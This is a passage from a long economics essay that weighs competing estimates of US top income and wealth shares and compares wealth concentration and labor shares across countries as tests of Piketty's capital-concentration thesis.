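| Under-reported income | By the results of tax audits | By reported income | 2.0 |
| Retirement income | By taxable withdrawals and account balances | By withdrawals, including some transfers between accounts | 1.0 |
| Unit of analysis | Individuals, ranked by size-adjusted income | Adults, with couples' income split equally | 0.1 |
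| Government consumption | Half equally per person, half by after-tax income | All by after-tax income | 1.3 |
| Government deficits, excluding Social Security | By federal income taxes paid | Half by taxes, half by transfers received | 0.4 |

The disagreement about retirement income began with a mistake by Piketty and colleagues. When an executive moves $5 million from one pension plan to another, the amount can appear on a tax return as a nontaxable distribution, although it is not new income. Piketty and colleagues had used such amounts to estimate who earned retirement income, which assigned too much of it to rich people, who make the largest transfers. They later corrected most of the problem, which lowered their recent top shares by about a percentage point. Auten and Splinter think Piketty and colleagues still count too much of these distributions as income.

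Sales taxes and corporate income outside retirement accounts add another 0.7 points each. National income at market prices includes sales taxes, so Auten and Splinter assign these taxes to people according to how much they spend. Piketty and colleagues object that a tax on bread then raises the measured pretax income of the poor. Their objection seems right, because the tax gives poor families no extra money to spend.

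### Under-reported income

In an earlier round of the dispute, Splinter had already called under-reported income the most consequential difference, in a reply posted in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter responds to Saez and Zucman* (2020). Piketty and colleagues assign business income missing from tax returns in proportion to reported profits, which gives about half of it to the top 1%. Auten and Splinter give the top 1% about 15% of it, based on their reading of audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). If national income is 1,000, of which 50 is missing business income, and the top 1% receive 140 of the other 950, their share of national income is about 16.5% under the first method and 14.8% under the second.

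| | Without the missing income | Assigned by reported profits | Assigned by audit results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of the top 1% | 140 | 165 | 147.5 |
| Income of everyone else | 810 | 835 | 852.5 |
| Share of the top 1% | 14.7% | 16.5% | 14.8% |

The two methods differ by (50% − 15%) × 5%, or 1.75 percentage points. In the actual 2014 economy, the missing amount was about $0.8 trillion out of $15.2 trillion, which produces a gap of almost 2 points.

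Estimates based on audits assign less unreported income to the top 1% than the proportional method does, partly because many people who hide income report a loss. A restaurant owner might report a $20,000 loss while concealing $60,000 in cash sales. The proportional method assigns him none of the missing income, because he reports no profit, and assigns it to owners who report one.

Iselin and Reck (2024), in *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States"*, note that about two thirds of estimated under-reporting comes from a statistical adjustment for income that auditors failed to detect. Auten and Splinter assume that this undetected income is distributed like the detected income. But random audits of individuals do not systematically examine the books of pass-through businesses, which provide about a third of the top 1%'s income, and they almost never detect money hidden offshore.

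A simplified version of the method in Iselin and Reck shows how the assumption affects the trend:

effect on the top share = M × (E − R)

M is under-reported income as a share of national income, E is the top 1%'s share of under-reported income, and R is the top 1%'s share of reported income. In the audits they use, E is 11.4%. R rose from 8.4% in 1960 to 17.6% in 2019. If M is 5% in both years, including under-reported income changes the top 1%'s income share by +0.15 points in 1960 and −0.31 points in 2019. Holding E constant while R doubles therefore reduces the measured rise by almost half a point.

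Iselin and Reck also find that the proportional method exaggerates the rise. If the top 1% receive the same share of each type of missing income as they do of reported income of that type, missing income adds 0.52 points to the rise between 1962 and 2014. The method used by Piketty and colleagues adds about 0.6 points more, because assigning the income person by person moves people with large reported profits up the ranking. On this evidence, the true figure is between the two teams' estimates, somewhat closer to Piketty and colleagues' estimate.

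In *Comment on Auten and Splinter (2023)*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2023) objected that Auten and Splinter's assumptions imply that most business income of the bottom 99% is untaxed today, although most of it was taxed in the 1960s. *Measuring income inequality*, a Brookings primer by William Gale, John Sabelhaus and Samuel Thorpe, puts the untaxed share at more than 70% for the bottom 99% and 20% for the top 1%. Gale and his coauthors report that a proportional adjustment matched published IRS incomes better in their own work with household survey data.

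### The dispute over partnerships

Some business income is legally missing from tax returns. If a partnership buys a $1 million machine that will last ten years, tax law may let it deduct the full cost in the first year, while the national accounts deduct about $100,000. The other $900,000 counts as income in the national accounts but doesn't appear on any tax return that year. The difference reverses in later years, but the total difference across all partnerships can stay positive as long as their investment keeps growing.

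In *Income Inequality in the United States*, a critique of Auten and Splinter's article of the same title, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024) calculate that this excess depreciation reached $411 billion in 2019. They found that Auten and Splinter's computer code assigned $343 billion of excess depreciation to owners of sole proprietorships, such as farmers and ride-share drivers. The top 1% receive about 80% of taxable partnership income but only 15% of taxable income from sole proprietorships. Moving the $343 billion, about 2% of national income, from sole proprietors to partners raises the top share by about 1.3 points. Almost all of this adds to the rise since 1979, because excess depreciation was negligible in 1980.

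After this and five other corrections by Piketty and colleagues, Auten and Splinter's pretax top share rises by 7.7 percentage points between 1979 and 2019, instead of 4.4. In Piketty and colleagues' own series, the share rises by 8.3 points. They call some of the assumptions they replace errors and others only questionable.

Auten and Splinter replied later in 2024 with an analysis that linked the tax returns of partnerships and S corporations to those of individuals, and the results supported their original allocation. Clarke and Kopczuk, economists outside both teams, point out in *Measuring Income and Income Inequality* (2025) that the reply measured total depreciation and had to approximate the excess. But they also doubt that partnership income is a good guide to who benefits from excess depreciation. Much of that income comes from finance, while the largest deductions probably come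 from capital-intensive businesses such as real estate and utilities. A real estate investor whose deductions cancel out his taxable profit would be assigned none of the missing income under the proportional method, even though he earned some of it.

In a version of their comment dated August 19, 2026, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) still identify partnership income as the largest pretax difference. They now attribute three quarters of the gap, in both the 2019 level and the rise since 1979, to eight differences in method. They were less cautious in 2024, when they wrote that correcting the problems made the two sets of estimates similar.

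Clarke and Kopczuk compare published series in which the top 1% share of income in recent years ranges from less than 9% to almost 25%. Rather than choose one estimate, they suggest treating the estimates as bounds that depend on assumptions. That is reasonable for the level of the top share, but the range is misleadingly wide for anyone interested in one kind of income, because it mixes income before and after taxes and includes series with capital gains.

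### After taxes and transfers

The teams disagree most about the trend in income after taxes and transfers. The table gives the top 1% share as Brookings reports it.

| | 1960 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Before tax, Piketty and colleagues | 13% | 19% |
| Before tax, Auten and Splinter | 10% | 14% |
| After taxes and transfers, Piketty and colleagues | 9% | 15% |
| After taxes and transfers, Auten and Splinter | 8% | 9% |

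Piketty and colleagues estimate that government lowers the top share by about 4 points in both 1960 and 2019. Auten and Splinter estimate that it lowers the share by about 2 points in 1960 and 5 points in 2019, which offsets most of the pretax rise. They emphasize that transfers grew from 5% to 16% of national income over this period and that taxes became more progressive, mainly because they were cut for people with low and middle incomes. The two teams distribute the transfers themselves in much the same way, differing by only about 0.1 points in 2014.

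Public services are harder to assign. Government consumption, such as defense, policing and schools, is about 17% or 18% of national income. Auten and Splinter allocate half of it equally per person. Piketty and colleagues liken this to a basic income of $4,500 per person in 2019, or $18,000 for a family of four, that the family cannot spend. Piketty and colleagues instead assign all government consumption in proportion to after-tax income, which implies that governments spend far more on a rich child's schooling than on a poor child's. Gale and his coauthors think a reasonable estimate may lie between the two.

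Allocating deficits requires a guess about who will repay them. Auten and Splinter assume that taxpayers will do so in proportion to the federal income taxes they pay now, which places much of the burden on the rich. In the 2018 estimates, Piketty and colleagues assumed that half the burden would fall on people who receive transfers. They now argue that a deficit should not change the measured distribution, since nobody has yet paid for it.

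Auten and Splinter tested alternative assumptions and found after-tax top income shares for 2019 between 7.5% and 9.3%. But they kept their own allocations of under-reported income and excess depreciation in those tests, so the narrow range does little to settle the main dispute.

### What both teams accept

Both teams find that the top 1%'s pretax share fell between 1962 and 1979 and rose afterward. Even in Auten and Splinter's series, it grew from 9.4% in 1979 to 13.8% in 2019, and the top 0.01%'s share roughly doubled, from 1.1% to 2.3%. The teams also agree that income reported on tax returns became much more concentrated, and that taxes and transfers reduce inequality. The evidence therefore supports a substantial rise in pretax top incomes since 1979, but the size of the after-tax rise remains uncertain.

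A higher top income share is only indirect evidence for the capital-concentration thesis, because much top income is pay, as Piketty acknowledges. Pass-through profit is about a third of the top 1%'s income, and Smith and his coauthors estimated that three quarters of it is pay for the owners' work. If they are right, about a quarter of the top 1%'s income is labor income recorded as profit, and salaries add to that labor income.

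The distribution of capital income is closer to what the thesis predicts, and the teams differ sharply on it. Piketty and colleagues calculate that the top 1%'s share of taxed capital income rose from 22% in 1979 to 45% in 2019, while its share of untaxed capital income fell from 21% to 16% under Auten and Splinter's assumptions. Most capital income is untaxed, so these figures imply that the top 1% received about a fifth of all capital income in both years. One reason this share did not rise is that retirement accounts, which spread ownership more widely, held 4% of corporate stock in 1960 and have held around half since 1985.

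Piketty and colleagues argue that Auten and Splinter's result conflicts with the rise in top wealth shares. Auten and Splinter reply in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023) that their estimates are broadly consistent with that rise.

Both teams also leave out increases in asset prices because national income excludes them, as Splinter explains in an abstract on TaxProf Blog (*Splinter*). If a founder's shares gain $10 billion, only his part of the company's profit that year counts as income. Ownership of capital can therefore become much more concentrated without a matching rise in either team's estimate of the top income share.

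## Disputed estimates of top wealth in the United States

The second of the seven claims is that ownership of capital becomes more concentrated among people. Top wealth shares are a more direct test of this than top incomes. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of American households owned 32.5% of household wealth, according to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports that this is the highest share since the series began in 1989. The 1989 column of the table also uses figures from the same accounts, as cited in *As the 1 percent get richer, the average American is still falling behind* (Duren).

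| Share of household wealth | Third quarter of 1989 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 22.8% | 32.5% |
| Next 9% | 38.0% | 36.4% |
| Next 40% | 35.7% | 28.8% |
| Bottom half | 3.5% | 2.3% |

The top 1%'s share of wealth rose by almost ten percentage points, and about seven of those points came from households between the median and the top tenth. But the United States has no annual wealth tax, so no agency records what each family owns. Economists infer it from surveys, estates, rich lists and income tax returns.

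### The sources and their biases

Every three years, the Federal Reserve interviews several thousand families for its Survey of Consumer Finances, which asks what they own and owe. The survey leaves out the 400 richest Americans on the *Forbes* list to protect their privacy. It also relies on owners to value their private businesses, and the values they give are high. Smith, Zidar and Zwick find in *Top Wealth in America* (2023) that pass-through businesses make up about half of the wealth of the top 0.1% in the survey but less than a quarter in their own estimates.

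Estate tax returns list a dead person's assets in detail, and researchers use death rates to estimate the wealth of the living from them. If 2% of 70-year-old men die in a year, each estate stands for 50 men. But rich people live longer. If only 1% of rich 70-year-old men die, each large estate should stand for 100 men, and using the 2% rate captures only half of their wealth. Heirs also have a reason to undervalue assets. The estate series that Wojciech Kopczuk and Emmanuel Saez published in 2004 shows almost no rise in the top 1% share of wealth between the early 1980s and 2000. Saez and Gabriel Zucman later argued that a growing gap in life expectancy had hidden the rise.

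*Forbes* can value stakes in listed companies accurately, because anyone who owns more than 5% of such a company must disclose the holding. It knows much less about private firms and debts. An entry may also cover a whole family, and Smith and colleagues estimate that the 400 entries could represent about 2,370 adults. They also cite evidence that estate tax collections are much smaller than the list implies.

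The Distributional Financial Accounts combine quarterly national totals for each kind of asset with the survey's evidence on who owns them, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026). The most detailed data available on the top 0.1% date from 2022, as Mint's *The gap between the rich and the very, very rich* notes, so the 2026 shares depend heavily on how asset prices have changed since then. The accounts also assume that every group owns the same mix of stocks, as Eric Zwick points out in Osmonbekov (2026), *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*. If the very rich own more of the technology stocks that have risen fastest, the accounts understate their gains.

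### Capitalizing income

Income tax returns cover far more rich people than the survey does, but they show income instead of wealth. The capitalization method converts one into the other:

wealth = capital income / rate of return

Interest income of $1 million on a tax return implies $100 million of wealth at an interest rate of 1% and $25 million at 4%. The tax return does not show the person's rate, so the researcher has to assume it.

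In their 2016 article on American wealth since 1913, Saez and Zucman assumed that everyone earns the same return on a given type of asset. They calculated that return by dividing the total income from the asset type reported on tax returns by the total value of those assets in the national accounts. Using this method, they estimated that the top 0.1% share of wealth rose from 7% in 1978 to 22% in 2012, almost as high as in 1929, and that the top 1% share reached about 42%.

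Smith and colleagues showed that the assumption fails for interest. They linked Americans' taxable interest between 2001 and 2016 to the banks, partnerships and other payers it came from. Most people earned it on bank deposits that paid well under 1% in 2016. The rich earned much of theirs from investment partnerships that hold risky loans and distressed debt, for which the researchers estimated a return of about 6%. They estimated that the average rate on interest-paying assets was nearly 1% for the bottom 99.9% and 3.8% for the top 0.01%.

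Assuming equal returns also exaggerates the trend, because errors in the rate matter more when rates are low. If ordinary savers earn 8% and a rich family earns 11%, capitalizing the family's $1 million of interest at 8% gives $12.5 million instead of $9.1 million, an overestimate of 38%. If the rates are 1% and 4%, the gap is still three points, but the estimate is four times the correct figure. Under equal returns, interest-paying assets account for 4.3 points of the 4.9-point rise in the top 0.1% share between 2001 and 2016. In Smith and colleagues' estimates, the share rises by 2.3 points, of which these assets account for 1.0.

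Smith and colleagues also valued private businesses by comparing their profits, sales and assets with those of listed companies. This added wealth at the top, because some rich owners report losses for tax purposes while their firms hold valuable assets. In *Trends in US Income and Wealth Inequality*, Saez and Zucman (2020) responded to an early draft of this work. Their revised series also uses higher interest rates for the rich, estimated from estate records matched to income tax returns. The table compares the results, using the same total wealth in every row.

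| | Top 1%, 2016 | Top 0.1%, 2016 | Top 0.01%, 2016 | Rise in the top 0.1% share, 1978–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal returns, as in Saez and Zucman's 2016 article | 38.9% | 20.4% | 10.5% | 13.0 points |
| Saez and Zucman's revision | 36.3% | 18.4% | 9.3% | 11.3 points |
| Smith and colleagues | 33.7% | 15.7% | 7.1% | 8.6 points |

The two teams' estimates have moved closer together. Smith, Zidar and Zwick (2020) put the top 0.1% share of wealth in 2016 at about 14%. Smith, Zidar and Zwick (2021) raised it to 15.0%, and the published figure is 15.7%. Both teams' series show the share more than doubling after 1978. After Smith and colleagues adjusted the Survey of Consumer Finances for comparability, it showed a rise of 4.3 percentage points between 1989 and 2016, close to their own estimate of 4.6. Researchers agree much more closely about wealth than about after-tax incomes.

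### The richest 24,000 adults

Most of the remaining gap concerns the top 0.01%, about 24,000 adults in 2016. In *Top Wealth in America: A Reexamination*, Saez and Zucman (2022) objected that Smith and colleagues miss much of the wealth of billionaires, whose companies often pay no dividends. For 2016, the method multiplied a person's dividends by 33 and realized capital gains by 3.7 to estimate the value of their shares. Warren Buffett received no dividends from Berkshire Hathaway and sold no shares, so the method valued his $72 billion stake at zero. It valued Jeff Bezos's $61 billion stake in Amazon at about $5 billion. The five largest individual stakes in listed companies were worth $263 billion in total, but the method valued them at $37 billion.

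Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such people. When they replaced their richest 400 couples with the *Forbes* list, the top 0.01% share rose from 7.1% to 8.0%, which closes about two fifths of the gap. They prefer their own figure because of the problems with *Forbes*, but these mainly concern private firms and families. Public filings establish the value of Buffett's shares, so the objection to their method seems right for listed companies.

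The second objection is less conclusive. The partnerships behind the 6% return paid only 3% of all the interest that partnerships distributed. Saez and Zucman calculate a return of about 2% for American hedge funds, which hold ten times as much in interest-paying assets as those partnerships. If interest from partnerships and similar sources reflected a 2.5% return, the interest-paying wealth of the top 0.01% would be 1.6 times as large. But Saez and Zucman infer the hedge funds' 2% from market yields on the kinds of assets the funds hold, not from the interest the funds paid, and pension funds and foundations also own part of these funds.

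Saez and Zucman also argue that Smith and colleagues undervalue businesses that rich people own through other partnerships. If a holding partnership owns an oil company, the partnership's tax return doesn't show the oil company's sales or depreciation, so a valuation based on that return is too low. With all three corrections, the two estimates of the top 0.01% share are close. The true figure is probably nearer to Saez and Zucman's 9.3% than to 7.1%.

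### Social Security as wealth

All these estimates leave out future Social Security benefits, the public pensions that most retired Americans receive. Sylvain Catherine, Max Miller and Natasha Sarin calculated what these benefits are worth, after subtracting the payroll taxes workers still have to pay. They found that the total rose from about $7 trillion in 1989 to about $41 trillion in 2019, when it made up almost half of the wealth of the bottom 90%. Counting it as wealth removes most of the rise in top wealth shares over those thirty years.

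Counting Social Security rights as wealth can reduce the measured rise in the top 1%'s share. In a hypothetical economy, all other wealth totals 100 in both of two years, and the top 1% own 27 of it in the first year and 34 in the second. Social Security rights are worth 20 in the first year and 40 in the second, and the top 1% hold only 1% of them because benefits have a ceiling. With these rights included, the top 1%'s share rises from 22.7% to 24.6%, or about 2 points instead of 7.

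Much of the growth in these rights came from lower interest rates. Suppose a worker will retire in 20 years and then receive $20,000 a year for 20 years. At an interest rate of 5%, this promise is worth about $94,000 today. At 1% it is worth about $296,000, although the payments are the same. Lower interest rates raise the value of stocks in the same way, and every estimate of top wealth counts those gains, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the growth in these rights as an accounting illusion.

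Whether to count Social Security as wealth depends on the question. A measure of how well families can live in old age should include it, because workers who expect a public pension need to save less. A test of the capital-concentration thesis should exclude it, because these rights, like Swedish state pensions, give their holders no control over companies. They are also mainly a claim on taxes from future workers' wages, so they give retirees no share of capital's income. Catherine, Miller and Sarin show that a growing welfare state offset much of the effect of concentrated ownership on economic security, but they do not show that ownership became less concentrated.

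Private pension funds are different because they own stocks and bonds, and all the series above include them. Some employers have promised pensions without setting aside enough money. When Smith and colleagues also count these promises, the top 1% share in 2016 falls by a further 1.8 percentage points.

### Saving and returns

In Smith and colleagues' series, the top 0.1% share rose from 7.1% to 15.7% in 38 years, so the group's wealth grew about 2.1% a year faster than total wealth. The group's members changed over that period, so the extra growth can come from new entrants as well as from old fortunes growing.

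Saez and Zucman's 2016 article emphasized saving. If asset prices are steady and all groups' wealth grows at the same rate, each group's share of wealth depends on how much of the country's saving it does:

share of wealth = share of income × (group's saving rate / average saving rate)

If the top 1% receive 12% of income and save 25% of it while the country saves 10%, they end up with 30% of the wealth. If their share of income rises to 16%, they end up with 40%. Saez and Zucman found that top incomes had risen and that the bottom 90% had almost stopped saving, while the top 1% saved about a third of their income. But they calculated saving from the growth of estimated wealth, so if they overstated the bonds of the rich, they also overstated how much the rich saved.

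Piketty's r minus g argument is about owners who reinvest the return on an existing fortune. In Saez and Zucman's explanation, much of the new saving came instead from higher top incomes, which include the pay of managers and professionals. Their finding that the wealthiest Americans are younger than in the 1960s also fits this explanation better than it fits a growing class of heirs.

Higher returns could have a similar effect. Using Norwegian tax records, Andreas Fagereng, Luigi Guiso, Davide Malacrino and Luigi Pistaferri found in 2020 that returns rise with wealth and that the same people tend to earn high returns consistently. Laurent Bach, Laurent Calvet and Paolo Sodini found the same pattern in Sweden and attributed it mainly to the rich taking more risk. According to Smith and colleagues, Bach, Calvet and Sodini also attribute most of the historical increase in Sweden's top wealth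 shares to differences in returns. An extra two percentage points of return each year, if reinvested, would be almost enough to produce the American increase.

Piketty expected this too, noting that the largest university endowments earn higher returns than small ones. The Norwegian data only partly support his account of inheritance, though, because parents' and children's returns are just mildly correlated. An heir may receive a fortune without having the ability or risk tolerance that produced it.

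### House prices and share prices

The rich mainly own businesses and stocks, while the middle class mainly own homes. Moritz Kuhn, Moritz Schularick and Ulrike Steins (2020) recovered household surveys going back to 1949 and found that this difference explains much of the movement in American wealth shares. For long periods, rising house prices kept middle-class wealth growing even though incomes lagged. In The Straits Times' *Rich Americans had a good 2025. Everyone else fell behind*, Kuhn describes inequality as "a race between the housing market and the stock market".

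Mortgages magnify the effect of house prices on homeowners' wealth. If a family owns a $200,000 house and owes $150,000, a 10% rise in the price increases its home equity by 40%, and a 25% fall eliminates it. Beren reports that the bottom half's share of wealth fell from 4.1% in 1992 to less than 1% after the housing crash of the late 2000s and has only partly recovered.

Rising share prices explain most of the recent increase at the top. Of the $14.5 trillion that the top 0.1% gained between the end of 2019 and June 2026, about $10 trillion came from stocks and mutual funds, according to Mint. Capital gains are part of r, so a stock boom widens the gap between r and g while it lasts. But Piketty's theory depends on a lasting gap, and share prices cannot outgrow profits forever. Zwick told Osmonbekov that the latest divergence within the top 1% seemed to him to come from particular shocks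 rather than a deep structural change. Part of the longer boom came from companies keeping more of their output for shareholders, which could last longer than a change in investors' mood.

### Lower taxes on the rich

In 2021, Joachim Hubmer, Per Krusell and Anthony Smith used one model to compare several causes of rising wealth inequality. They simulated an economy whose households differ in earnings, patience and returns, then changed taxes, wages and asset returns to match their changes in the United States. They concluded that the fall in tax progressivity since the late 1970s was the most important cause, and that changes in asset returns affected the timing of the rise. In their model, more unequal earnings and the falling labor share explained far too little of the increase in wealth inequality.

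If a fortune earns 5%, cutting the tax on its return from 60% to 30% lets the owners keep an extra 1.5 points a year. If they reinvested it, that would account for most of the 2.1 points above. The effect depends on how much the taxes rich people actually paid fell, which was much less than the fall in legal rates.

Of all these causes, this one is closest to Piketty's, because the gap that matters in his theory is between growth and the after-tax return on capital. It also fits his view that the outcome depends on politics. "There's nothing natural about this", he told a reporter in 2026, and he said it was all due to policies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*. This cause gives little support to the idea that a falling labor share drives wealth concentration. The timing also gives that idea little support, since top wealth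 shares began rising around 1978 and the evidence for a real fall in the labor share is strongest after 2000.

### Founders and heirs

A fortune of $1 million that earns 5% a year takes 142 years to reach $1 billion, even if its owners spend nothing and pay no tax. Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg became billionaires within a few years of founding their companies, because investors placed a high value on the companies' expected profits. The gap between the return on capital and economic growth (r minus g) explains little about how such fortunes arise.

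Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh found that the share of people on the *Forbes* list who had grown up wealthy fell from about 60% in 1982 to about a third in 2011, while the share who were the first generation to run their business rose from about 40% to about 70%. Most people on the 2011 list who had not grown up wealthy came from comfortable families, not poor ones. Piketty objects that such lists overrepresent founders, because a large stake in one company is easier to find than an heir's diversified investments.

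The list also covers only a small part of top wealth. In 2016 its 400 entries held $2.4 trillion, about 3% of household wealth, while the top 1% held about a third. Many others in the top 1% own mid-sized private firms. In the top 0.1% by wealth, 37% of households earn most of their income from businesses, 26% from capital gains and only 10% from wages and salaries, according to an analysis by Owen Zidar and Zwick that Mint cites. These figures do not show which owners inherited their businesses.

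Using surveys that ask directly about inheritance, Edward Wolff and Maury Gittleman found that gifts and inheritances fell from 29% of American household wealth in 1989 to 19% in 2007, while wealth was becoming more concentrated. Both figures are probably too low because people forget or understate what they received, but under-reporting would explain the fall only if it had grown. The figures also cover all households, and the share may have changed differently among the wealthiest. In an interview about their article, Smith, Zidar and Zwick (2023) emphasized entrepreneurs and other stockholders, but said they were still investigating how important inherited wealth is.

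The evidence therefore suggests that most of the increase since 1980 did not come from old family fortunes compounding in the way Piketty feared. He argues that every founder's fortune eventually becomes an inherited one. In his book, he notes that between 1990 and 2010 the fortune of Liliane Bettencourt, who inherited the cosmetics company L'Oréal, grew about as fast as that of Bill Gates. Many of the founders at the top of the American list are still alive. How their fortunes grow and are divided and taxed after they die will be a better test of his theory than the decades in which they made them.

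## Differences between countries

The sixth of the seven claims is that wealth should concentrate in every capitalist country, because Marx presented concentration as a law of capitalism. A country where wealth has not concentrated does not automatically refute the capital-concentration thesis, because a stronger force can outweigh a real tendency. Air resistance slows a feather's fall without refuting gravity, and physicists can measure air resistance without watching a feather fall. A defender of the thesis likewise has to name the counterforce, measure it separately and predict what will happen when it weakens. If the only sign of a counterforce is that wealth failed to concentrate, no country could ever count against the thesis.

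### Labor shares outside the United States

Karabarbounis and Neiman measured the global decline in the labor share within the corporate sector because that sector seemed to exclude housing and the self-employed. Gutiérrez and Piton (2020), in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share*, show that this is true of American accounts but not of most others. Elsewhere, the corporate sector also includes cooperatives, some partnerships and, in France, the bodies that run rent-controlled housing. Dwellings make up 1% of the corporate sector's produced fixed assets in the United States, 16% in the European Union and 30% in France. In Italy, the self-employed work about 15% of the sector's hours, and the accounts record their earnings as profit.

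Labor receives about 6% of the income from housing and 66% of other corporate income. If housing grows from 5% to 10% of a corporate sector's value added, the sector's labor share falls from 63% to 60%, even if no employer changes what it pays.

Gutiérrez and Piton corrected the labor share by removing real estate from each country's business sector and assuming that the self-employed earned the same hourly pay for their labor as employees in their industry. In advanced economies outside the United States, the uncorrected corporate labor share fell by 8.6 percentage points between 1975 and 2012, while the corrected business labor share rose by 0.4 points between 1970 and 2015. Among the seven largest rich economies, the corrected share fell substantially only in the United States and Canada.

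Some of the difference between countries comes from the choice of starting date. In continental Europe and Japan, labor shares rose during the oil crises of the 1970s, when wages kept growing although productivity slowed, and fell back in the 1980s. Measuring from 1980 still shows a decline there, but it mostly reversed a recent gain. The British result is less certain than the others because self-employment grew quickly in Britain. Assuming that the self-employed earn the same wages as employees adds 4.4 points to the British trend between 1987 and 2011, but many may earn less.

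Global figures still show a decline. The World Inequality Lab's *Regional Wealth Inequality*, a chapter of its 2026 report, puts labor's share of world income at 61% in 1980 and 53% in 2025. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that the share was 52.4%, 1.6 points lower than in 2004. These figures cover whole economies, including housing, and they depend on which countries grow fastest. For example, if labor receives a constant 65% of income in rich countries and a constant 50% in poor ones, the global labor share falls from 62% to 59% when the rich countries' part of world income falls from 80% to 60%.

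OECD economists reported in 2017 that labor shares had fallen over two decades in about two thirds of the countries they studied. They too found that the decline mattered less once they excluded housing, the public sector, and farming and mining.

If the corrected series are right, they count against every explanation based on technology alone. Equipment became cheaper and firms invested more in software and research in all rich regions during the 1990s and 2000s, but labor shares outside North America were roughly stable. Labor's share of manufacturing income fell sharply in the United States but not in Europe. Gutiérrez and Piton suggest that competition weakened in some American industries, or that the same technology had different effects under different institutions. Either way, the fall in the labor share looks more like a development specific to certain countries than a general law.

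### Wealth in Europe and the United States

Accumulation has been much more widespread. According to the World Inequality Lab, the world's wealth rose from just over four times annual world income in 1995 to more than six times in 2025. But ownership has become more concentrated in some regions than in others. The richest 1% own 25% of household wealth in Europe and 34% in North America and Oceania.

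Trends in wealth concentration also vary within Europe. Bertrand Garbinti, Jonathan Goupille-Lebret and Piketty found a moderate rise in French wealth concentration since the 1980s, with large swings caused by asset prices. Paolo Acciari, Facundo Alvaredo and Salvatore Morelli estimated that the top 1% share of wealth in Italy rose from 16% in 1995 to 22% in 2016. In Germany, Thilo Albers, Charlotte Bartels and Moritz Schularick found that nearly all the long fall in the top 1% share happened between 1914 and 1952, with little change since.

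Thomas Blanchet and Clara Martínez-Toledano (2023) attribute the higher American concentration to house prices, which rose more relative to share prices in Western Europe. Suppose that in each of two countries the richest 1% own 20 units of shares and 5 of housing, while everyone else owns 10 of shares and 65 of housing. The richest 1% then hold 25% of the wealth in both countries. Even if nobody saves anything, that figure rises to about 30% in a country where share prices triple and house prices double, and falls to about 20% in one where house prices triple and share prices double.

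House prices qualify as a counterforce because economists can measure them without looking at wealth shares. But they are awkward for Piketty's account because he counts houses as capital. The housing boom in Europe raised β, the ratio of capital to income, and also helped keep ownership from concentrating.

### The dispute over Britain

In May 2014 Chris Giles, the economics editor of the *Financial Times*, accused Piketty of transcription errors and unexplained adjustments in his wealth data. He objected that Piketty's European average gave Sweden the same weight as Britain, which has about seven times as many people. His most serious charge concerned Britain, where Piketty put the richest tenth's share of wealth in 2010 at about 71%, while an official household survey put it at 44%. Giles concluded that the data showed no clear rise in European wealth inequality since 1970.

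Piketty replied that the figures for earlier decades came from estate tax records, which capture large fortunes better than surveys do. Adding a survey figure to the end of that series makes inequality appear to fall steeply only because the source changed. It would also make Britain appear more equal than Sweden, which he found implausible.

Piketty was right about the method, but his own figures for Britain have not held up well either. In 2018, Alvaredo, Atkinson and Morelli rebuilt the British series from estate records and put the recent wealth share of the top 1% at around a fifth, compared with 28% in Piketty's book. Their estimate was only modestly above the low point in the 1980s, so Giles was right to doubt a large increase, although he used the wrong evidence.

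### China, Japan and Sweden

China had the fastest increase. Piketty, Li Yang and Gabriel Zucman estimated that the richest tenth's share of Chinese wealth rose from about 41% in 1995 to 67% in 2015. The state was selling housing and companies to private owners during this period, so the increase shows how quickly new private ownership can become unequal. It tells us much less about the effects of accumulation in an established capitalist economy. The same is true of Russia and Central Asia, where the top 1% now hold 46% of wealth, the highest share of any region.

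According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, which covers every country, the richest 0.001% of people own three times as much as the poorest half of humanity. The report's figures are more reliable for some countries than for others. In *Global wealth inequality on WID.world*, Bajard, Bauluz and colleagues (2025) report having direct wealth data only for countries that hold about three quarters of the world's household wealth. Some of these series are out of date, including China's, which ends in 2015.

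For the remaining countries, Bajard and colleagues estimate the distribution of wealth from the distribution of income. They rank all countries and years by the income share of the top 10%, on a scale from 0 to 1, and average the observed wealth distributions, giving more weight to those with a similar rank. A country 0.27 away on the scale still counts 61% as much as one with an identical rank, so the estimates are pulled toward the average. Estimated wealth inequality can change only if income inequality changed. Japan, Canada and Sweden are on the list of imputed countries, although Sweden is also plotted among the observed ones. These estimates therefore cannot show whether wealth became more concentrated in Japan.

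Another weakness is that the uncorrected European figures contain only about $1.0 trillion of billionaire wealth for 2024, compared with almost $3.0 trillion on the *Forbes* list. The two totals nearly match for North America. Bajard and colleagues add the missing billionaires, which barely changes the top 1% share, but they say they may still be underestimating that share significantly. If the direct European data also miss fortunes just below a billion, part of the gap between Europe and the United States is measurement error.

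Sweden abolished its inheritance tax in 2004 and its wealth tax in 2007. It could have been an unusually good test of the conditional version of the thesis, in which concentration returns once governments lift the restraints on capital. But the government kept records of what each Swede owned because of the wealth tax, and stopped when the tax ended. Estimates from other sources put the top 1% share of wealth at around 20%, close to its level in the 1970s.

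### A regression test of r minus g

Acemoglu and Robinson tested Piketty's mechanism with data on the top 1% share of income in up to 28 countries, some of it going back to the 1870s. They asked whether the share was higher when the gap between r and g was unusually wide for that country and that year. Because nobody knows exactly what return the rich earn, they measured the gap in three ways. The first assumed the same r everywhere, so that only growth differed. The second used government bond yields after inflation, and the third used estimates of the marginal product of capital minus depreciation.

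In annual data, eight of the nine main estimates were negative, whereas Piketty's theory implies positive ones. When bond yields were used to measure the return on capital, a one-point wider gap was associated with a top share 0.04 to 0.07 points lower. Over periods of ten or twenty years, some estimates were positive and others negative, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

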